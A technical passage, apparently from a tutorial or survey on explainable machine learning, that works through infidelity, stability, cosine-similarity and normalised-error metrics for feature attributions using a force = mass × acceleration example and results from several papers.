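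Correcting the units can make infidelity worse. With Gaussian perturbations, it rises from 0.0101 for the raw contributions to 0.0326 for the converted ones. The converted contributions are average slopes between zero and the input, which for this function are half the slopes at the input. The raw contributions happened to be closer to the slopes at the input.

Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing gradient-type and contribution-type explanations separately, and did so in their experiments. Aldeia and de França use a definition that multiplies any explainer's scores by the perturbation without converting them first, which puts SHAP and integrated gradients at a disadvantage in their physics benchmark.

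### Every perturbation has its own best explanation

For any distribution of perturbations, the explanation with the lowest possible infidelity is

ψ* = (E[ppᵀ])⁻¹ E[p·(f(x) − f(x − p))]

This is the least-squares solution an analyst would get by drawing many perturbations, recording the fall in output for each, and fitting a linear regression of the falls on the perturbations with no intercept. Yeh and colleagues write the same solution as a weighted average of integrated gradients along the paths from x − p to x.

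LIME also fits a linear model to perturbed inputs. Subhash and colleagues describe its explanations as optimal for infidelity, which is true only if LIME uses the same perturbations and weights as the evaluator, omits its complexity penalty, and fits a linear model that matches the original model's output at x.

Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar explanations are optimal for particular perturbations:

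- **A tiny step in one feature at a time** gives the gradient as the step shrinks to zero.
- **A single jump to a baseline** gives any explanation that satisfies completeness, once each score is multiplied by the distance from the baseline.
- **Setting one feature at a time to zero** gives occlusion scores, which record how much output is lost without each feature. For the running example these are (6, 6, 0), or (3, 2, 0) after division by the inputs.
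- **Setting random subsets of features to zero**, with suitable weights, gives Shapley values.

The weights in the last case depend on how many features a subset contains. If d is the total number of features and k is the number removed, the weight of a subset is proportional to

(d − 1) / (C(d, k)·k·(d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of size k. When k equals d the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the scores must add up exactly to the fall in output when every feature is removed. Consider just mass and acceleration, with contributions a and b. Removing either feature, or both, reduces the force by 6 newtons. The scores must satisfy a + b = 6 and, subject to that, make (a − 6)² + (b − 6)² as small as possible. The solution is a = b = 3, the Shapley values from a zero baseline.

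A jump to a single baseline provides much weaker evidence, because any explanation for which 2ψ₁ + 3ψ₂ + ψ₃ = 6 has an infidelity of 0. One such explanation is (0, 0, 6), which gives all the credit to the dummy feature x₃. Here the matrix E[ppᵀ] has no inverse, so the optimal explanation is not unique. Yeh and colleagues suggest using a pseudo-inverse, which selects the shortest optimal vector. That vector is (0.86, 1.29, 0.43), which still gives the dummy a positive score.

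Adding noise to the baseline makes the solution unique but does not solve this problem. Yeh and colleagues propose the perturbation p = x − z, where z is a random point near the baseline. With a baseline of zero and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the optimal explanation for the running example is again about (0.86, 1.28, 0.43), with an infidelity of 0.0258. The explanation (1.5, 1, 0), which correctly gives the dummy feature zero, has a higher infidelity of 0.0326. All the perturbations are close to (2, 3, 1), so they provide little information about which feature is responsible for the fall. Spreading the credit over all three features keeps each attribution small, which limits the error from the noise. An explanation can therefore have the lowest possible infidelity and still credit a feature that the function does not use.

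#### Choosing a perturbation in practice

For images, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches of random size and position, because removing scattered pixels has little effect when the surrounding pixels carry much the same information. On MNIST, the explanation they optimised for this perturbation had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for Kernel SHAP, 1.88 for integrated gradients and 2.38 for the gradient multiplied by the input. When they switched to the perturbations that define Shapley values, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

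Sarpong and Commey describe Gaussian perturbations as a test of robustness to noise and perturbations of a few features as a test of feature removal. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025), which replaces square patches with random values, notes that any distribution of perturbations introduces a bias, and it interprets its scores only as faithfulness under one protocol. A related problem affects deletion and insertion, which remove or restore features in order of importance and track the output. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of explainers on these metrics is highly sensitive to the values that replace the removed features.

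The evaluator's choice of perturbation determines which explanation gets the best infidelity score, so it is in effect a choice of reference explanation.

### For small perturbations, the reference is the gradient

When p is small, the fall in output is approximately pᵀ∇f, where ∇f is the gradient at x. The error of the forecast is then approximately pᵀ(ψ − ∇f). Squaring this and taking the average gives

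INFD ≈ (ψ − ∇f)ᵀ Σ (ψ − ∇f)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the perturbations, assuming that they average zero. The matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Infidelity is thus approximately a weighted squared error between the explanation and the gradient. If the features vary independently, the formula simplifies to a sum over features:

INFD ≈ Σⱼ σⱼ²·(ψⱼ − ∂f/∂xⱼ)²

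In this version the symbol Σⱼ means "add up over the features", and σⱼ is the standard deviation of the perturbation of feature j.

The contributions (3, 3, 0) differ from the gradient (3, 2, 0) by 1 in the second score, so the formula gives 0.1²·1², or 0.01. The exact value is 0.0101. For (1.5, 1, 0), the differences are −1.5 and −1, so the formula gives 0.1²·(2.25 + 1), or 0.0325. The exact value is 0.0326. The gap of 0.0001 in both cases comes from the curvature of the function, and for this function it is the same for every explanation.

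Curvature matters more as the perturbations grow. Doubling σ multiplies the gradient's infidelity in the running example by 16, from 0.0001 to 0.0016. Yeh and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gradient's infidelity that depends on the fourth power of the perturbation's size and the square of the maximum curvature. If the function is linear, the gradient predicts every change exactly.

#### How the covariance weights the errors

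The covariance matrix determines how much each error adds to infidelity. Suppose an explainer wrongly gives mass an attribution of zero and returns (0, 2, 0). With σ = 0.1 for every feature, its infidelity is 0.0901. If mass is in grams and σ is still 0.1, the true slope for mass is 0.003 newtons per gram, and a perturbation of 0.1 grams hardly affects the force. The same explanation then has an infidelity of about 0.00000009, although it is just as wrong.

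Aldeia and de França avoid this problem by using the covariance of the training data multiplied by a constant λ, which they set to 0.001. Each feature's perturbation then has a standard deviation about 3% of the feature's own, whatever its units. Because the perturbations are small, this version of infidelity mainly measures the distance from the gradient for smooth functions. Features that vary more than others in the data also count for more.

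Correlated features create another difficulty because errors in their scores can cancel out. The explanation (4, 1, 0) overstates the slope for mass by 1 and understates the slope for acceleration by 1. With independent perturbations of σ = 0.1, its infidelity is about 0.02. If the perturbations of mass and acceleration have a correlation of 0.9, the infidelity falls to about 0.002. The two features nearly always move together, so the explanation predicts the total change fairly well even though it divides that change wrongly between them. Using the covariance of the data keeps the perturbed inputs realistic but makes such mistakes harder to detect.

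### Rescaling the explanation

Some explainers return scores on an arbitrary scale. An evaluator can remove the effect of scale by multiplying the predictions by a factor β before calculating the error:

β = E[pᵀψ·(f(x) − f(x − p))] / E[(pᵀψ)²]

β is the multiplier that makes infidelity as low as possible for the given explanation. Yeh and colleagues call this optimal scaling and use it in their experiments, and Gevaert and colleagues include β in their formula. Captum offers the scaling as an option but leaves it off by default, so published scores may not be comparable even when they use the same perturbations.

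With Gaussian perturbations of σ = 0.1, β is 1 for the gradient, and its infidelity stays at 0.0001. For the contributions (3, 3, 0), β is 5/6 and infidelity falls from 0.0101 to 0.0051. For (1.5, 1, 0), β is 2 because these scores are exactly half the gradient, and infidelity falls from 0.0326 to 0.0001, the same as the gradient's.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* uses rescaling so that the metric reflects agreement in direction, not scale. But β can be negative, so the rescaled metric also ignores a reversal of every sign. For example, the explanation (−3, −2, 0) implies that more mass and more acceleration both reduce the force, yet its β is −1 and its infidelity after rescaling is also 0.0001. Without rescaling, its infidelity would be 0.5201.

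Rescaling also makes the single jump to a baseline useless as a test, because there is only one fall in output to predict and a suitable multiplier, β, can make almost any prediction match it. The gradient predicts a fall of 12 and the raw contributions predict 15. With β set to 0.5 and 0.4 respectively, both predictions become 6, which is the actual fall, and both score 0. The metric needs several different perturbations to distinguish between explanations.

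For an explanation of all zeros, β would be zero divided by zero, so the library attribench sets it to 0. Infidelity then equals the average squared change in output, which is 0.1301 in the Gaussian example. No rescaled explanation can score worse than this, because β can always be set to 0. Without rescaling, an explanation can score worse than all zeros, as (0, 0, 6) does with 0.4901.

Infidelity has the units of the output squared, even if the explanation is rescaled. If the force is in millinewtons instead of newtons, all the infidelities in the running example become a million times larger. So an infidelity of 0.01 for one function and 5 for another does not show that the first explanation is more faithful. Dividing infidelity by the score of the all-zero explanation would remove the units. In the Gaussian example, the contributions (3, 3, 0) would then get about 0.08 without rescaling,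 so their squared error is about 8% of the squared error from predicting no change.

### Querying the true function instead of the model

Infidelity normally tests whether an explanation describes the fitted model, including any mistakes the model has learned. The earlier model f̂ = x₁·x₂ + 0.1·x₃ wrongly uses the dummy feature, and its gradient at (2, 3, 1) is (3, 2, 0.1). With Gaussian perturbations of σ = 0.1, this explanation has an infidelity of 0.0001 when the evaluator queries f̂. The gradient of the true function, (3, 2, 0), has an infidelity of 0.0002 because it omits the effect of x₃ on the model.

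If the evaluator queries f instead, the two explanations swap scores. The explanation (3, 2, 0.1) now predicts an effect of x₃ that does not exist, and its infidelity is 0.0002. Infidelity now measures how well the explanation describes the process that generated the data, rather than the model. An explainer that accurately reports the model's error therefore scores worse than it would if the evaluator queried the model.

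The gap can be much larger if f̂ is a decision tree, which predicts a constant value within each region of the input space. If the perturbations stay within the region containing (2, 3, 1), the model's output does not change. An explanation of all zeros then has an infidelity of 0 on f̂, the best possible score, and describes the tree faithfully at that scale. Its infidelity on f is 0.1301, because small changes in mass and acceleration do affect the force.

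Aldeia and de França also run the explainers on f and score the explanations on f. This involves no fitted model, so any infidelity comes from the explainer, the perturbations, and the limits of describing a curved function with one number per feature.

### Does low infidelity help people?

Yeh and colleagues tested whether explanations with low infidelity help people identify what a model relies on. They created images with a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained two classifiers. For the first classifier, the picture and caption always agreed in the training data. It learned to use the picture, and was 90% accurate with the picture alone and 50% accurate with the caption alone. For the second, the researchers replaced the picture with one from another class 60% of the time. It learned to use the caption, and was 98% accurate with the caption alone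 and 50% accurate with the picture alone. The researchers therefore knew approximately which half each classifier relied on.

The 16 participants each completed eight tasks, one for every combination of two models and four explainers. The explainers were the gradient, a smoothed gradient, integrated gradients, and an explanation optimised for infidelity. In each task, participants saw an image with its caption, the model's prediction and an explanation, and had to say whether the model relied on the image or the caption. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

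| Explainer | Infidelity | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Optimised for infidelity | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Accuracy rises as infidelity falls, and Yeh and colleagues conclude that the metric generally agrees with human judgement in this setting. But the evidence for a general relationship is weak. Each explainer received only 32 answers, and the numbers correct were 15, 16, 17 and 28. The first three results are indistinguishable from guessing, even though those explainers' infidelities range from 0.35 to 0.55.

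The result depends on the optimised explanation, which Yeh and colleagues designed to answer the same question they asked the participants. They optimised it for perturbations that removed either the left or right half of the image, so that it would show how much the prediction depended on each half. They acknowledge that its infidelity was the lowest by construction. The study supports the claim that people benefit from an explanation designed to answer their question, but it provides little evidence that lower infidelity makes other explanations more useful.

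## What does stability measure, and when is an unstable explanation correct?

Stability, unlike infidelity, reruns the explainer at nearby inputs and measures how much the scores change. Aldeia and de França define it as the mean squared distance between the explanation of a point and the explanations of its neighbours:

S = E[‖ψ(x) − ψ(x′)‖²]

The neighbour x′ is a random point close to x. The double bars mean vector length, so the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of scores. The result is 0 if the scores never change, and higher values mean a less stable explanation.

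Aldeia and de França treat a high stability value as a sign of an unreliable explainer. This is reasonable only if the correct attribution scores barely change around x. For a curved function they do change, and an explainer that reports the change accurately gets a worse stability value than one that ignores it.

### The score for a product of two features

In the running example, f = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3, 1), we draw neighbours by adding independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to each feature. Suppose the first neighbour is (1.9, 3.05, 0.8). The gradient there is (3.05, 1.9, 0) instead of (3, 2, 0), a squared distance of 0.05² + 0.1² = 0.0125. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline attribute half of the force to mass and half to acceleration. The force at the neighbour is 5.795 newtons, so both scores fall from 3 to 2.8975, a squared distance of 0.0210.

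The averages can be calculated exactly. If mass changes by d₁ and acceleration by d₂, the gradient (x₂, x₁, 0) changes by (d₂, d₁, 0). Its stability is the mean of d₁² + d₂², which is 2σ² = 0.02. For integrated gradients, the squared distance is half the squared change in force. That squared change has a mean of 0.1301, so their stability is about 0.065.

An explainer that returns the same vector for every input gets a stability score of 0, the best possible. This holds whether the vector is (3, 2, 0), which is correct at this point, or (0, 0, 6), which gives all the credit to the dummy feature.

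### Average change and worst-case change

Aldeia and de França credit the metric to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, but that paper defines a different quantity. Its formula looks for the worst neighbour within a distance ε and divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖ψ(x) − ψ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

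This is the local Lipschitz ratio, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also use in a companion paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018). Plumb, Perer and colleagues use the mean squared form in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) and also credit it to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola.

Yeh and colleagues use a third version, max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the explanation within a given radius of the input, without the division. The table shows all three versions for the running example, with a radius of 0.1 for the two worst-case measures.

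| Explainer | Mean squared change | Local Lipschitz ratio | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any constant vector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.02 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.065 | 2.6 | 0.26 |

The three measures agree here, but they differ when an explanation jumps. Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and equal to the input otherwise, so its gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. At x = −0.001, a neighbour just past zero is about 0.001 away, so the Lipschitz ratio is about 1,000, while max-sensitivity is 1. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity partly because it stays finite whenever the scores are bounded, while the ratio can grow without limit.

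The mean squared change depends on how many neighbours cross the jump. With σ = 0.1, it is about 0.5 at x = −0.001, because nearly half the neighbours are positive. At x = −0.2, only about 2% are positive and the mean drops to 0.02. Max-sensitivity with a radius of 0.25 is still 1 there, so the mean is a poor guide to rare but large changes.

The worst case is harder to compute than the average. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst neighbour with an optimisation algorithm that could run most explainers 200 times per point, but LIME and SHAP only 40 times because they are slow. A limited search can miss the worst neighbour, so the true ratio may be higher than the estimate. An average needs no search, only enough draws. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) averages the absolute changes in the scores over five neighbours. In the running example,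 estimating the mean squared change of the gradient from five draws would give a standard error of about 45% of the true value, and 100 draws would reduce it to 10%.

Dai and colleagues write that their definition exactly mirrors that of Yeh and colleagues, but Yeh and colleagues take a maximum. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) finds that researchers broadly agree on the idea of stability but not on names for its measures. Readers comparing published values therefore have to check the formulas.

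#### Stability of the ranking

Some users care only about which features matter most. Jaccard stability takes the k highest-ranked features at x and at a neighbour, and divides the number of features in both sets by the number in either. It averages this ratio over the neighbours, so a score of 1 means the set of top features is the same at x and at every neighbour. Higher scores are better, unlike with the other measures.

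Aldeia and de França set k = 1, so each comparison scores either 0 or 1. At (2, 3, 1) the gradient ranks mass first by a wide margin, and almost no neighbour changes that, so the stability score is 1. At (3, 3.05, 1) the gradient is (3.05, 3, 0), and about 36% of neighbours put acceleration first. Jaccard stability falls to 0.64 because the two features are nearly tied, although the mean squared change is still 0.02. A constant explanation gets a perfect score on this measure too.

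### Choosing the neighbours

Plumb and colleagues standardise every feature to a variance of one and then add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. They report that the choice of σ was not critical, but they checked this with a fidelity metric, which compares a linear explanation's predictions with the model's outputs. Stability is more sensitive to σ. In the running example, doubling σ quadruples the gradient's stability score from 0.02 to 0.08.

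Aldeia and de França object that independent noise can produce neighbours unlike the training data, especially when there are many features. They instead draw neighbours from a Gaussian centred on x with the same scaled covariance they use for infidelity, λ·cov(X) with λ = 0.001. The noise then follows the scale and correlations of the features. If mass and acceleration each had a standard deviation of 1 in the data, the gradient's stability would be 0.002.

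Correlations in the noise can change which explainer looks more stable. Suppose heavier objects tend to accelerate less, so that the noise in mass and acceleration has a correlation of −0.9, with σ still 0.1. The two changes then largely cancel out in the force, and the integrated gradients score falls from 0.065 to 0.011. The gradient score stays at 0.02, so the gradient is now less stable than integrated gradients. With a correlation of +0.9, the integrated gradients score is 0.119.

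Gaussian noise makes little sense for categories such as a person's sex or type of offence. For the COMPAS data on reoffending, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used other people in the test set as neighbours instead. This keeps every input realistic, but a given person may have few close neighbours.

#### Units and random explainers

Scaling the noise to the data stops the features' units from affecting the neighbours, but the units can still affect the scores. If mass is in grams instead of kilograms and its noise is scaled to match, the gradient's stability falls from 0.02 to 0.01, because the score for mass is a thousandth of its former size and its changes add almost nothing to the metric. The contributions from integrated gradients are in newtons either way, so their stability is still 0.065. Rates and contributions have different units, so comparing 0.02 with 0.065 can't establish that the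 gradient is the more stable explainer. Halving every score would also divide the metric by four without improving the explanation.

Dividing by the size of the explanation reduces this problem. The survey describes measures by Agarwal and colleagues that compare relative changes in the explanation with changes in the input, the model's internal representation or its output.

Explainers that draw random samples, such as LIME, also vary between runs on the same input. If each of the three scores has random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every run, this adds 0.015 to the mean squared change, even if the correct explanation is the same everywhere. Dai and colleagues therefore measure consistency separately, by explaining the same point several times. Without this check, an evaluator may mistake sampling error for a response to the input.

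### Why a correct explanation moves

When the noise is small and independent, stability is approximately

S ≈ Σⱼ Σₖ σₖ²·(∂ψⱼ/∂xₖ)²

where σₖ is the standard deviation of the noise in feature k. The formula adds up how strongly each score responds to each feature. If the explanation is the gradient, these responses are the second derivatives of the function, which measure its curvature. The exact gradient can therefore score 0 only where the function is locally linear. For x₁·x₂, two second derivatives equal 1 and the rest are zero, which gives 2σ², or 0.02.

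When the generating function f is known, an explainer's stability on f is a better target than 0. Aldeia and de França report this value for each explainer as the robustness of the true model. In the running example, a gradient explanation of a good model should score about 0.02, and a score far above or below that is a warning.

A stability score can be too low. The linear model f̂ = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6 matches the true force and the true gradient at (2, 3, 1), but its gradient is (3, 2, 0) everywhere. Its stability is a perfect 0 because the model misses the interaction between mass and acceleration. Aldeia and de França point out that the partial effects of linear models are always at least as stable as those of symbolic regression models, which search for a formula.

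A stability score can also be too high. The model f̂ = x₁·x₂ + 0.01·sin(50·x₁) is never wrong by more than 0.01 newtons, but the sine term changes its slope for mass by up to 0.5 in either direction. The model's exact gradient has a stability of 0.33, more than 16 times the reference level. This explanation describes the model correctly, and its instability reveals a fault in the model that the small prediction error doesn't show.

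A stability score at the reference level does not prove that an explanation is right. An explainer that swapped the attributions of mass and acceleration would return (x₁, x₂, 0), which also scores 0.02. Adding 100 to every attribution would also leave the stability score unchanged.

#### When the prediction hardly changes

A model's output can be nearly constant while its gradient changes quickly, as in the ripple model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that the two versions look almost the same. The classifier's probability for its predicted breed, bull mastiff, went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient-based explanation changed markedly. They conclude that most popular explainers are not robust. However, because the gradient can change this quickly, the new explanation of the photograph may be as faithful to the classifier as the old one.

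The two researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They write that no single value of their ratio is ideal, and that whether an explanation should be robust when the model is not depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see every influence on the output, including unstable ones. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the influences that persist from one input to the next, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. An explanation of the ripple model should therefore include the ripple if it is used for debugging, but omit it if it is used to understand the phenomenon.

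*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the worst-case change in an explanation. The limit is the product of how fast the model's output changes with the input and how fast the explanation changes with the output. The paper proves that some models and explanations reach this limit exactly, so no tighter one holds in general. Integrated gradients in the running example come very close to it for small changes, because both non-zero scores are half the output. The limit is not useful for the gradient, which can change when the output does not. For example, the points (2, 3, 1) and (3, 2, 1) both have an output of 6, but their gradients are (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0).

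### Does stability reward empty explanations?

Yeh and colleagues concede that a constant explanation minimises max-sensitivity but is useless. They also accept that some explanations are naturally sensitive, so forcing them to be stable could make them less faithful to the model. They therefore advise against minimising sensitivity alone, and argue that moderate smoothing can lower both sensitivity and infidelity.

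The smoothing method SmoothGrad averages the gradient over Gaussian noise. In the ripple model, noise with σ = 0.1 cancels the ripple almost completely and leaves (x₂, x₁, 0). Stability falls from 0.33 to 0.02. Infidelity on the fitted model, with perturbations of the same size, falls from about 0.0020 to 0.0002, because the smoothed slope predicts the effect of those perturbations better than the exact slope at one point.

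Too much smoothing raises infidelity. If mass and acceleration both average 1 in the data, averaging the true gradient over the whole data set gives (1, 1, 0) for every input. Stability is then 0, but infidelity at (2, 3, 1) is 0.0501, compared with 0.0001 for the true gradient at that point.

#### The condition for improvement

Yeh and colleagues prove that the infidelity of a smoothed explanation is at most

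C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the original explanations around the point. C₁ compares two quantities. One is how much the function's response to a perturbation varies between neighbouring points, and the other is how badly the neighbours' explanations predict the response at x. C₁ is small when the explanation varies much more than the function does. C₂ is the share of the squared error that remains after averaging, and it is small when neighbouring explanations err in opposite directions. So smoothing is guaranteed to help if the function behaves similarly at nearby points and the errors of the explanations largely cancel out.

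The published theorem requires C₁ to be at most 1/√2, or about 0.71. That condition is too loose, because the denominator is positive only when C₁ is below 0.25, and infidelity cannot be negative. If C₁ is 0.01, the denominator is 0.8, and the theorem guarantees an improvement on the neighbourhood average when C₂ is below 0.8.

#### What smoothing did in experiments

The researchers tested SmoothGrad on MNIST and two photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 (small images) and ImageNet (larger ones). Lower values are better in every column.

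| Data and explainer | Max-sensitivity before | After | Infidelity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

On MNIST, smoothing cut the gradient's sensitivity by 73% and its infidelity by 55%. Sensitivity was unchanged to two decimal places on CIFAR-10, and infidelity hardly changed on ImageNet. Neither measure got worse in any of these tests, so greater stability does not have to reduce faithfulness.

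The same experiments show that the most stable explanation need not be the most faithful. On ImageNet, the explanation that Yeh and colleagues optimised for low infidelity had, as intended, the lowest infidelity (0.04), but it also had the highest sensitivity (1.33), so a ranking by stability would have put it last.

The amount of smoothing also affects stability. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz ratio of SmoothGrad is at most the function's largest gradient divided by twice the standard deviation of the smoothing noise. The same limit applies to C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. Doubling the standard deviation halves the limit, but the theorem does not show how much smoothing is possible before the explanation stops describing the model near the input.

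#### Changing the model instead

Plumb and colleagues make explanations more stable by penalising a model during training if a linear approximation fits it poorly around the training points. On the Boston housing data, the stability score of LIME fell from 0.0047 to 0.0012, with almost no change in prediction error. In a user study, 54 participants used explanations to decide which features of a house to change to reach a target price. They needed 8.0 steps on average with the penalised model and 11.5 with the ordinary one. The penalty improved fidelity as well as stability, so the study does not show which of the two helped.

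On images of digits, penalising changes in the model's output around each image reduced the gradient's stability score from 6.94 to 0.0008, while accuracy stayed at 99%. Such a penalty also tends to shrink the gradients, and the metric is proportional to the square of their size, so some of the improvement may come from smaller gradients rather than steadier ones.

### Counting only unchanged predictions

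If a small change to an image makes a classifier switch from "dog" to "cat", the explanation ought to change too. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore compares explanations only when the model's top class is the same before and after the change. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar altered about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MS-COCO in five ways: a rotation of 15 degrees, a shift of 20 pixels, a 50% increase in brightness, added noise, and heavy JPEG compression. They ran four explainers on four neural networks.

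The suite scores each pair of explanations from 0 to 1 on three components, where higher means more stable, and averages them. The first is structural similarity, which compares local patterns in the two maps of scores. The second is the correlation between the two rankings of pixels, rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation. The third is the Jaccard overlap of the 100 highest scores. These are the results for ImageNet:

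| Explainer | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Grad-CAM, which scores broad regions of an image using a late layer of the network, was the most stable method on all three data sets. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its coarse map, often just 7 by 7 cells, absorbs small changes before they can affect the ranking of regions. A constant explanation has the same advantage in a stronger form. The researchers caution that a perfectly stable explainer may consistently highlight irrelevant features.

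The filter removed most of the data. On average, 34.5% of predictions passed it after noise, 30.9% after rotation, and about 1% or fewer after each of the other three changes, so the comparison between types of change is mostly between rotation and noise. The suite's average pass rate for ImageNet, 63.3%, also conflicts with its highest published rates for the five changes, which would allow an average of at most 41% for any data set. The ranking of the explainers is more credible than the exact numbers because it was the same on every data set.

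Explanations were less stable under rotation than under noise, and the researchers infer that tests using only noise overestimate robustness. However, the suite compares the explanations pixel by pixel without rotating them back. If rotation moves a dog's head to another part of the image, a correct explanation moves with it, and the suite counts that movement as instability.

The correct explanation can change even when the prediction does not. In the running example, moving from (2, 3, 1) to (2.1, 2.857, 1) leaves the force at 6 newtons. Integrated gradients from zero still give (3, 3, 0), but the gradient changes from (3, 2, 0) to (2.857, 2.1, 0). Both explainers are correct at both points.

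## How do cosine similarity and normalised error compare an explanation with the true one?

Stability does not detect errors such as swapping the scores for mass and acceleration. To detect them, an evaluator has to compare the scores with a reference explanation, e, for example by cosine similarity or normalised error.

### The two formulas

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the explanation and the reference:

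cos(e, ψ) = Σⱼ eⱼψⱼ / (‖e‖·‖ψ‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies each feature's score in the explanation by its score in the true one, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two score vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Multiplying every score in an explanation by the same positive number does not change the result.

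Normalised error, or NMSE, divides the squared distance between the two vectors by the spread of the true scores:

NMSE(e, ψ) = Σⱼ (eⱼ − ψⱼ)² / Σⱼ (eⱼ − ē)²

Here ē is the average of the reference's scores across the features. NMSE is 0 for a perfect explanation and has no upper limit. The division removes the output's units, so NMSE, unlike infidelity, stays the same if the force is in millinewtons instead of newtons.

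For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3, 1), take the gradient (3, 2, 0) as the reference. Its squared length is 13. Its average score is 5/3, so the spread is (4/3)² + (1/3)² + (5/3)², or 4.67. Consider one explanation that doubles every score and another that swaps the two features:

| Explanation | Cosine similarity | NMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (3, 2, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Doubled (6, 4, 0) | 1 | 13/4.67 = 2.79 |
| Swapped (2, 3, 0) | 12/13 = 0.92 | 2/4.67 = 0.43 |

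The metrics rank the two faulty explanations in opposite orders, and which ranking is more useful depends on what the reader wants from the scores. A reader who wants to know whether an extra unit of mass or of acceleration raises the force more needs only the ratio of the scores, which only the doubled explanation gets right. A reader who wants to forecast the effect of adding 0.1 kilograms needs the size of the mass score. The true rise is about 0.3 newtons, and the swapped explanation's prediction of 0.2 is closer than the doubled explanation's 0.6.

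### Scoring each test point, then averaging

For local explanations, Aldeia and de França run the explainer on both f̂ and f at each of 30 test points. They calculate the cosine similarity and the NMSE between the two outputs at each point, then average each metric over the points.

Suppose the fitted model is the earlier linear one, f̂ = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6, and the explainer is the gradient. The explanation is (3, 2, 0) at every input, but the reference explanation changes with the input.

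| Test point | Reference | Cosine similarity | NMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 1) | (3, 2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (3, 3, 1) | (3, 3, 0) | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| (5, 1, 1) | (1, 5, 0) | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The average cosine is 0.90 even though the explanation at the third point is bad. It ranks mass as more important than acceleration, whose true slope is five times as large. DFKI's *Helper Functions*, part of a catalogue of evaluation metrics by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, calls the mean the most natural way to combine points, but adds that some researchers report the worst case instead, which here is a cosine of 0.71.

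DFKI passes on a recommendation to evaluate explanations only on inputs for which the model's prediction is correct and sufficiently confident, so that the score reflects the explanation rather than the quality of the prediction. In this example, the model is right at the first two points (6 and 9 newtons) but predicts 11 newtons instead of 5 at the third. Dropping the third point raises the average cosine similarity to 0.99 and cuts the average NMSE to 0.08. But the filter does not guarantee a correct explanation. At (3, 3, 1), the model predicts the force exactly but has the wrong gradient, which is possible because two functions can have the same value at a point and different gradients there.

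### How the two metrics are linked

The squared distance in the numerator of NMSE expands to

‖e − ψ‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖ψ‖² − 2·Σⱼ eⱼψⱼ

Let r be the length of the explanation divided by the length of the reference. Then ‖ψ‖² is r²‖e‖², and the last sum is r‖e‖² times the cosine. Substituting both gives

NMSE = (1 + r² − 2r·cos) · ‖e‖² / Σⱼ (eⱼ − ē)²

The explanation therefore affects NMSE only through its angle to the reference and its relative length, r. The factor outside the bracket depends only on the reference and is 13/4.67, or 2.79, in the running example. The doubled explanation has r = 2 and a cosine of 1, so the bracket equals 1 + 4 − 4 = 1 and the NMSE is 2.79. The swapped explanation has r = 1 and a cosine of 12/13, so the bracket equals 2/13 and the NMSE is 0.43.

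The formula treats exaggeration and understatement differently. An explanation of all zeros has r = 0, which makes the bracket 1, so it gets the same NMSE as the doubled explanation even though it contains no information. Halving every score gives (1.5, 1, 0) and an NMSE of only 0.70, a quarter of the value for doubling. If the direction is right, understating the scores never gives a higher NMSE than returning all zeros, but exaggerating them can increase it without limit.

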